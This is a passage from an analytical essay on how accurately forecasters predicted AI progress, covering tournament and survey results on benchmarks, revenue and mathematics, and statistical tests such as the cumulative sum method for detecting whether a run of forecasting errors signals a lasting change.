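| MATH | Problems from secondary-school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three are benchmarks, and language models scored much higher on them than either group had expected. MATH problems require several steps of reasoning, and a model gets credit only for the correct final answer. MMLU tests knowledge at levels from school to professional exams. QuALITY has questions designed so that people could not answer them reliably by skimming the passage, so it tests whether a model can use a long text.

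The olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. They have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, most of which require a full proof, and about one in twelve contestants wins gold. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

On average, superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. However, all four events happened, so this comparison favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. To judge whether forecasters are too cautious in general, we also need to score the questions on which progress was slow.

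### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Two such questions were about climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected direct air capture, which uses machines to take carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

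Superforecasters expected less progress than domain experts on all six questions, four about AI and two about climate technology. This made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. If they had raised all their forecasts of technical progress after the surprises in AI, their climate forecasts would have become worse.

AI specialists were also too cautious. They gave the AI results about two to four times the probabilities that superforecasters did, but still put every one below 50%. Both groups also greatly underestimated spending on the largest AI training runs.

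### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 57th out of 100, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

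Large errors on a few questions can have little effect on an average like this. Suppose both groups gave 5% to each of 34 events that never happened, and gave the four AI results the probabilities in the table. Their Brier scores would differ by about 0.24 on the AI questions alone, but by only 0.24 × 4/38, or about 0.025, over all 38 questions. So a forecaster can have a good overall record and still be badly wrong about the one field that is changing quickly.

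The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts with those from two simple rules. One was to assume no change, and the other was to extend the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Both rules suited the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly. The comparison pools all subjects, so it does not show that either rule would have predicted the AI results.

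Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between types of forecaster. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does little when most of a group errs the same way, as both groups did on the AI tests.

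The results are also weak evidence about who is right about the more distant future. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Karger had expected this in 2024, arguing that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. The correlations concern estimates of risk, so they do not directly test forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster who underestimated MATH scores could still be right that a system with all four abilities will not arrive until 2060.

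### Whether the discount caused the errors

Superforecasters may have underestimated AI because they gave too much weight to past predictions that failed. The tournament can't establish that cause, because it didn't randomly assign some participants to study that history and others to ignore it.

The passages Hadshar quotes about missed predictions come from discussions of advanced AI, AGI and AI catastrophes, but the forecasting errors were measured on tests with near deadlines. Someone might distrust promises of AGI and still expect rapid progress on school mathematics. One team drew this distinction, writing that AI was beating expert predictions in particular domains but that this was not the same as AGI. Readers also cannot tell from a team's summary which members made an argument, and by the third stage superforecasters and experts were in the same teams.

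Other factors could also explain the superforecasters' low numbers. They may have known less about language models than the specialists did. They had also built their reputations on short-run political questions, where expecting little change is often sensible, and may have applied that habit to AI without considering AI's history. Their similar caution about hydrogen and carbon capture fits this second explanation, since skepticism based on AI's failures would not affect forecasts of hydrogen prices.

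The institute's account of the results compares superforecasters with experts, but not people who cited AI's missed predictions with people who did not. The second comparison would be more informative, especially among superforecasters answering the same benchmark questions. It could still mislead, because someone who already expected slow progress might mention the old failures only to justify a number chosen for other reasons.

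A proper test would be to give a random half of the forecasters a summary of past AI predictions before they answered. If that half gave lower probabilities than the other half to results that then occurred, the history would be at least partly responsible for the underestimates.

A related survey suggests that the comparisons people see can greatly change their forecasts. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was about 2%. After seeing the known probabilities of some rare events, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. But when the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so the examples may have influenced their answers without improving their reasoning.

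## When forecasts of AI began to err on the slow side

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on all four of its tests, and most forecasters have continued to underestimate it since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress. Sceptics learned from the 1960s that forecasters overestimate AI, so the errors must have changed direction at some point, at least for some kinds of question.

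The table lists forecasts by the date they were made. "Too slow" means AI advanced further, or reached a milestone sooner, than the forecasters expected. Several rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's members as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

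| Forecast made | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | How many of 32 tasks AI could do by early 2023 | About 9 | 10 | Very small |
| From 2019 | Metaculus users | Benchmark scores up to mid-2023 | Various | Higher on the whole | Too slow |
| From 2019 | Metaculus users | Computing power and number of AI papers | Various | Lower on the whole | Too fast |
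| Mid-2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Too slow |
| Mid-2021 | Hypermind forecasters | MATH score, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| Mid-2022 | 740 AI researchers | Wait for five tasks that ChatGPT could do | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
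| From December 2024 | 421 volunteers | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| From December 2024 | 421 volunteers | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| From December 2024 | 421 volunteers | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| From December 2024 | 421 volunteers | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
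| From December 2024 | 421 volunteers | Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | Chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | Solution announced in September 2026 | Too slow |
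| November–December 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, almost at once | Too slow |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |

### The 2016 survey and a test of the lateness factor

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers in February 2023 and judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought any count from 7 to 15 was defensible. The forecasts implied that AI would have done about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little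 better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Levermore then calculated how the researchers would have scored if they had made every wait longer or shorter by the same factor.

| Change to every predicted wait | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first row.) A sceptic who, remembering the 1960s, made each date 1.5 times later would have done worse than someone who always said 50%. Either AI researchers no longer expected too much too soon, or they had already allowed for that habit in their answers. The test covers only forecasts for the first five or six years, so it doesn't show whether their dates for human-level machine intelligence need correcting.

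Although the forecasts were good on average, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Most of the squared error came from forecasts that were too slow. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated, which put six tasks that did happen at 10%. Each adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the squared error, so together they account for 4.86 of a total of about 6.8, or 71%. The rounding somewhat exaggerates these errors, since the researchers' answers implied something nearer 15% for those tasks.

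In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the same survey a little later and counted 11 tasks as done, because by then AI could write a good school essay. The table gives his dates, with one later addition.

| Task | Researchers' 50% date | Year achieved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the level of the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | On time |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2021 | On time, or slightly late |
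| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year late |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 | 1 year late |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | On time |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Turn a video into a view from another angle | 2026 | 2021 | 5 years early |
| Transcribe speech in many accents | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
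| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years early |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2026 | 40 years early |

The last row is the addition. The researchers expected theorem proving to take longer than any other task, but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Levermore's label for the task also includes generating the theorems, and people posed most of these problems, so on a strict reading AI may have done only part of the task.

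Five tasks were overdue in 2023: handling telephone banking, folding laundry, learning Atari games within 20 minutes, and beating the best players of *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds*. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best *Angry Birds* players by then. AI had also not yet done another nine tasks with a median forecast of 2026, including assembling any Lego set, outrunning people over five kilometres and composing a top-forty song. The survey's overall accuracy depends heavily on those nine.

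Researchers' answers also varied with the wording of the question. When asked how long it would be until there was an even chance of a top-forty song by AI, they said ten years. But when asked for the probability of one within ten years, they said 27.5%. Rewording the question can change a forecast by more than correcting it by a factor of 1.5 would.

### The first large errors on benchmarks

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts erred on the fast side no more often than on the slow side. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference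 could have been due to chance.

Some of those overestimates have little to do with AI. One question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over a few months depends on conference deadlines. Without these questions, the forecasts would have erred more clearly on the slow side. But Prieto mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 other AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence of a bias towards expecting too much. So as late as mid-2021, a sceptic could still cite a recent record to support a small discount for overoptimism.

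In summer 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind that included questions about scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% in January 2021, when the benchmark appeared, to 13% by June 2022. They thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%.

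The contestants' forecasts had some expert support. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, larger models alone would not make substantial progress. Steinhardt had expected even lower MATH scores than the contestants, and believed most of his colleagues were more pessimistic than he was.

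He corrected the error within a year. In mid-2022 he forecast a range of possible scores on each test for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Participants in the 2022 tournament still forecast scores that were far too low on both tests.

### How the survey dates moved

Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers. When Alexander scored it in 2023, AI had achieved nine tasks before their new median dates and none after. It would be unfair to call this a complete reversal from 2016, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could be late yet.

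The researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being done as early as they were. ChatGPT could do five of the nine when OpenAI released it about three months after the survey, but the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. AI had already done three others before the survey, and it managed the last, the school essay, in 2023. One of the three finished tasks was poker, which the researchers predicted AI would master in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019. Some researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task, but that doesn't explain their errors on the five tasks ChatGPT could do.

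Alexander suggests that people pick a reasonable-sounding number of years and keep repeating it. Researchers who always say "six years" look brilliant if they say it six years before the event and foolish if they say it six months before. The data partly fit this. Someone who always gave the same number would have moved every date later by the six years between the surveys, while someone with a fixed date and no new information would not have moved it at all. The median task moved three years later, even though AI had improved a great deal between the surveys.

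The median forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in one from 2023. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, leave open whether researchers were responding to progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years. If researchers had only been repeating a customary number, it would have stayed at 45, so most of the change must have another cause, and progress in AI is the obvious candidate. The medians are still uncertain, because when researchers in 2016 gave a date for the automation of every occupation, which should amount to the same thing, their median was 2138.

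Forecasters elsewhere changed their minds even more. On Metaculus, the expected date for an early form of general AI dropped from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, and fell sharply in the spring of 2022, when Google published results for a larger language model. Alexander points out that this model mainly confirmed the existing scaling laws. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy moved her median forecast from 2052 to 2040 for AI that could transform the economy.

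### Open problems in mathematics

The largest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. Todd reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, 28 years before the median date.

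The LEAP experts' forecasts were closer but also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

Many panellists who gave low numbers argued from a base rate. People had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That implies a 4% chance of a solution each year, or about 9% for the 28 months from the survey to the end of 2027, which is almost exactly the experts' median. Participants who gave high numbers mostly ignored the base rate or said that AI had changed the situation. They cited gold medals at the mathematical olympiad, rising FrontierMath scores, and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company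 was close to solving one of the problems.

The outside view failed here because the cause behind the old record had changed. One success in 25 years measures how fast human mathematicians worked without much help from AI. That rate also rests on a single success, so the true rate could have been several times higher even before AI arrived.

Some of the low forecasts were more reasonable than they look. The prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Several panellists thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do, so their forecasts do not show how soon they expected a proof.

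### A group that expected fast progress

About half of the 421 volunteers who answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. According to Epoch AI, most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. If enthusiasts always expect too much, this group should have been much too optimistic.

The forecasters were close on benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which a human expert scores 1. They forecast 1.1 on RE-Bench, and the best model reached 1.13. They were too low on hacking and computer use, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software. Some had reasoned, correctly, that companies were training models to do well on this benchmark and that scores usually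 rise quickly once they start climbing, but progress still fell short of their forecast.

They also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.6%. Some individual predictions for the year were also slightly too optimistic. In *2025 in AI predictions*, one forecaster expected a model as good as OpenAI's o3 to fit in 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter, but the Chinese company DeepSeek didn't achieve this until the fourth.

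The survey's respondents were furthest off on revenue. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the current pace of sales extended over a year) reached almost double their forecast. Some of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, as the more optimistic respondents did, gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. One experienced participant, whose forecasts appear on Planned Obsolescence, found that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

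The volunteers who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, although the difference could have been due to chance. Epoch AI suggests that the two groups could do equally well because a person can expect high benchmark scores and still have long timelines. Those scores may be a poor guide to the rest of what a worker does.

The survey also shows how much the direction of error depends on who is forecasting. Starting in December 2024, this group predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Eight months later, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. The volunteers had the advantage of being asked by people who follow AI closely, but had less information than Todd.

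### The panel's forecasts and Todd's scoring

LEAP is a better guide to mainstream expert opinion, and its forecasts have been too low on nearly every benchmark with a result. Its median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 update to the benchmark addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in the answer key can lower scores, so results from after the update are not strictly comparable with earlier forecasts. But models had passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecast a year early on the original problems, so the update did not cause his error.

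Experts forecast scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. These percentages are imprecise because, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 53% would be eight. But the experts' 14% amounts to about two correct answers, and a model had beaten that by around the start of 2026.

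The research group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. LEAP's experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked realistic in October.

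Panellists have responded by raising their expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's views of AI's eventual impact nine months apart, on a ten-point scale of historic technologies. Experts moved up by 0.20 and superforecasters by 0.39. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts do. They also give a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 against 2050, whereas in 2022 they gave much later dates than the experts. (The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts consider 80% likely. Counting the other 20%, they give about a 40% chance by 2050.)

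Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. At the end of 2025, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help. The typical forecast of 4% was too low, but the error was much smaller than those on benchmarks.

Todd also compares revenue forecasts with results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and he puts the total at $100 billion by July. If that figure was more than $10 billion too high, the companies had not yet passed the forecast. The evidence is stronger by September, when he puts Anthropic alone at around $65 billion, so OpenAI needed only about $25 billion for the two to reach the forecast.

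Todd expected the revenue of leading AI companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He admits this may turn out too high, but he thinks the result will still fall within the range he gave.

### Scoring a prominent sceptic

Most sceptics in these surveys gave numbers, which makes their forecasts easy to score, but commentators rarely give them. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the predictions of Zitron, a publicist and newsletter writer whom Luu, who wrote the review, calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu had earlier reviewed futurists such as Kurzweil and found them generally wrong too, so he is not an obvious partisan.

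In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue rose by 22%, that of Google's parent company by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes other examples from the review. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes a programming tool, to sell at a fire-sale price and thought $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst by the second quarter of 2026. Luu found that most of Zitron's later predictions were either impossible to test or not yet due.

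Zitron's record is poor by the standard applied to Simon and Minsky, since he too made confident predictions with deadlines and missed. But one sceptic's record is weak evidence about others, just as Kurzweil's is weak evidence about all optimists, and Luu picked Zitron because he was famous. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai also quotes, complains that journalists keep turning to Zitron when more careful critics are available. Several of the failed predictions are also about company finances, and being wrong about Meta's revenue doesn't make someone wrong about what AI can't do.

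Zitron was also wrong about the present. In January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", but the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% in late 2024 to about 40%. A sceptic who doesn't notice past progress will keep discounting forecasts for outdated reasons. The researchers who in 2022 expected AI to master poker by 2027 had also missed progress that had already happened.

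### When the direction changed, and for what

Long-range forecasts make the shift toward overly slow predictions look larger than it is. If experts predict that AI will prove a great theorem in 2054, a proof in 2026 would show that they were too slow, but nobody can show before 2054 that they were too fast. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 20 milestones an even chance of happening within ten years, and four happen in the first five. Someone who scores the forecasts at that point will find four that were too slow and none that were too fast, even though the forecasters made no systematic error. The median of 2054 and LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have this problem.

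The fairest evidence therefore comes from questions with a fixed date that has passed or nearly passed. The 2016 survey, scored in early 2023, was balanced overall. So were the Metaculus forecasts, though they were too low on benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2021 contest were far too low on MATH and MMLU, and those in the 2022 tournament were too low on all four AI tests. The volunteers forecasting 2025 were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and about right on two. Most of the forecasts that LEAP and Todd made for the end of 2026 had already proved too low months before that date.

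Benchmarks are also a biased sample of what AI does. Researchers design them to be hard for current models, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and companies then train their models to do better on them. There is no yearly forecasting contest on how well robots fold laundry. If contests covered household work and reliability on the job as thoroughly as they cover mathematics, the errors would probably look more evenly split between too slow and too fast.

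Forecasts of AI performance on language, mathematics and programming tests began to consistently underestimate progress between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Revenue forecasts became too low later. Metaculus users had slightly overestimated economic indicators up to 2023, but by the end of 2025 even a group that expected rapid progress had underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Some forecasts still erred in the other direction. When Levermore and Alexander scored forecasts in 2023, they found that forecasters had expected too much of robots and game-playing programs, and in 2025 forecasters overestimated public concern.

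## Testing whether a run of errors means a lasting change

Forecasts of AI performance on language, mathematics and programming tests have mostly been too low since 2021. A run of errors like this can happen by chance. It can also follow from one sudden jump in ability, after which progress continues at its old pace, or it can be an early sign of a lasting change. Forecasters who drop the old base rate after every surprise will often drop it while it is still reliable. If they wait for certainty instead, they may keep using it for years after it has stopped working.

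Factories face the same problem when a machine may have slipped out of adjustment, and statisticians have developed tests for it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists other uses, from power networks to epidemics. Every such test has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change.

### The cumulative sum test

E. S. Page, a Cambridge statistician, published the cumulative sum test in 1954. It keeps a running total of errors in one direction, so that small errors count if they persist. A forecaster can apply it to AI in three steps:

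1. After each round of forecasts, subtract the forecast from the result and divide by the standard deviation of past errors, a measure of their typical size. This gives the standardised error, which is positive when AI did better than expected.
2. Update the total, *S*, with the formula *S* = max(0, previous *S* + standardised error − *k*).
3. Raise an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, *h*.

Subtracting *k* makes the total drift downwards while forecasts are unbiased. The best value of *k* is half the shift the forecaster wants to detect, so a *k* of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The total also never falls below zero. Otherwise, decades of overoptimistic forecasts would build up a large negative total and hide a later change.

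The table shows an invented series with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.

| Round | Standardised error | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in round 11. According to Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, the round after the last zero is an estimate of when the change happened. Here, that is round 6. No single error reached two standard deviations, so someone judging each round separately would probably have dismissed them all.

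The formula adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. If errors follow a normal curve, an error of half the shift is equally probable with or without a change, and larger errors favour a change. For a shift of one standard deviation, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the standardised error minus 0.5. The final total of 4.2 therefore means the errors since round 6 are e^4.2, or about 67, times as probable if a change happened then as they are if no change happened. This overstates the evidence because the forecaster picked round 6 after seeing the results, and the high threshold allows for that.

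Many forecasters give only a median, with no range to show how surprising a result is. A reader can still test their forecasts by counting the results above and below the median. Suppose results land above the median 50% of the time if forecasts are unbiased, and 80% of the time if there has been a lasting change. Each result above the median then multiplies the odds of a change by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each result below it multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Forecasts of AI benchmarks were too low on the whole in the 2021 contest, in the 2022 tournament and for 2026, while those for 2025 were mixed. Leaving out 2025, the other three rounds multiply the odds of a change by 1.6³, or about 4. This is modest evidence, although it ignores how large some of the errors were.

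### How long detection takes

A forecaster who has no opinion about when a change might come can't calculate the probability that an alarm is false. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that statisticians instead measure the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The software company SAS publishes these averages for many settings, and the table gives some for *k* = 0.5, in rounds.

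| *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Time to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

With one scored round a year and *h* = 4, a forecaster would take more than eight years on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Lowering *h* to 2 cuts this to four and a half years, but leads to a false alarm every 39 years on average. The chance of a false alarm within the first ten years is roughly 23%.

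A cleverer formula would not help much. Bourazas notes that no test with the same rate of false alarms detects the shift it is designed for faster than the cumulative sum test. That result concerns the worst case, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) shows that some other tests are quicker for many possible dates of change. But all of them face the same kind of limit. In the table, each step up in *h* makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds two rounds of delay for a shift of one standard deviation. Xie and colleagues give the theoretical reason, which is that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

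log(average time to a false alarm) / *D*

where *D* is the average evidence each round supplies after the change, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a shift of one standard deviation, *D* is 0.5, so making false alarms 2.7 times rarer costs about two more rounds. For a shift of two standard deviations, *D* is 2 and the cost is only half a round. Large changes are therefore much cheaper to detect than small ones.

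A forecaster could also score more rounds each year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks its members questions every month, and if the answers to one round also became known each month, eight rounds would take only eight months. This works only if the errors are independent, but neighbouring months mostly involve the same AI models. Bourazas shows that a test designed to give one false alarm every 200 rounds gives one every 38 rounds if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and run the test on the differences between the predicted and actual errors.

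The test also depends on knowing how large errors usually are. If they are twice as large as assumed but still centred on zero, the same test gives a false alarm about every 15 rounds. In the 2021 contest on the MATH benchmark, for example, the result was far outside the range that forecasters thought likely. If that range was reasonable, this one error would have set off an alarm at once. But the range may have been too narrow, as forecasters' ranges often are.

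One very large error also can't show that a change will last. A forecaster who wants evidence of persistence can cap each standardised error at 2. Each round then adds at most 1.5 to the total, so an alarm at *h* = 4 requires at least three rounds.

### Comparing two sets of forecasts

When there are too few rounds for a running total, a forecaster can compare two groups' probabilities directly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave all four AI results lower probabilities than domain experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave the MATH result a 21.4% probability and superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' forecast is 21.4/9.3, or 2.3. The other ratios are 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for gold at the mathematical olympiad.

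If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65. Suppose a forecaster began with odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the superforecasters' view of AI over the experts', perhaps because of the superforecasters' record on other subjects. The four results would shift those odds to about 6.5 to 1 in favor of the experts' view.

But the results may share a cause. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure language models, and a better way to train them would raise all three scores. If the four results amount to a single observation, a reasonable likelihood ratio is their geometric mean, the fourth root of 65, which is about 2.8. The odds would then still favour the superforecasters' view by 3.5 to 1.

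The truth is probably between these extremes. The formula used earlier for the failed predictions of human-level AI, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), roughly estimates how many independent results the four are equivalent to. Raising 2.8 to the power of that number gives the likelihood ratio.

| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent results | Likelihood ratio for the experts | Odds, starting from 10 to 1 for the superforecasters |
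|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 | 6.5 to 1 for the experts |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 | 1.4 to 1 for the experts |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 to 1 for the superforecasters |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 to 1 for the superforecasters |

The conclusion changes at a correlation of about 0.27. Four results are too few to measure the correlation, so choosing between the two groups depends on a judgement about how AI progress works. A correlation of 0.5 or more seems plausible, since the same few companies produced most of the advances by similar methods. The olympiad result is the most independent of the four, because the olympiad requires full proofs, but the systems that won gold came from the same line of research.

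Xie and colleagues describe a more exact way to handle dependence by asking how probable each result was given the ones before it. Suppose that after learning the MATH result, superforecasters would have raised their probability for MMLU from 7% to 50%, and experts from 25% to 60%. The MMLU result would then have a likelihood ratio of only 60/50, or 1.2, instead of 3.5. Future tournaments could ask for such conditional forecasts. A cruder method gives related questions less weight, as the forecasting site Metaculus did when it compared automated forecasters in *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*.

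The same correction applies to a sceptic's evidence, since the missed predictions of the 1960s also amount to roughly one independent failure.

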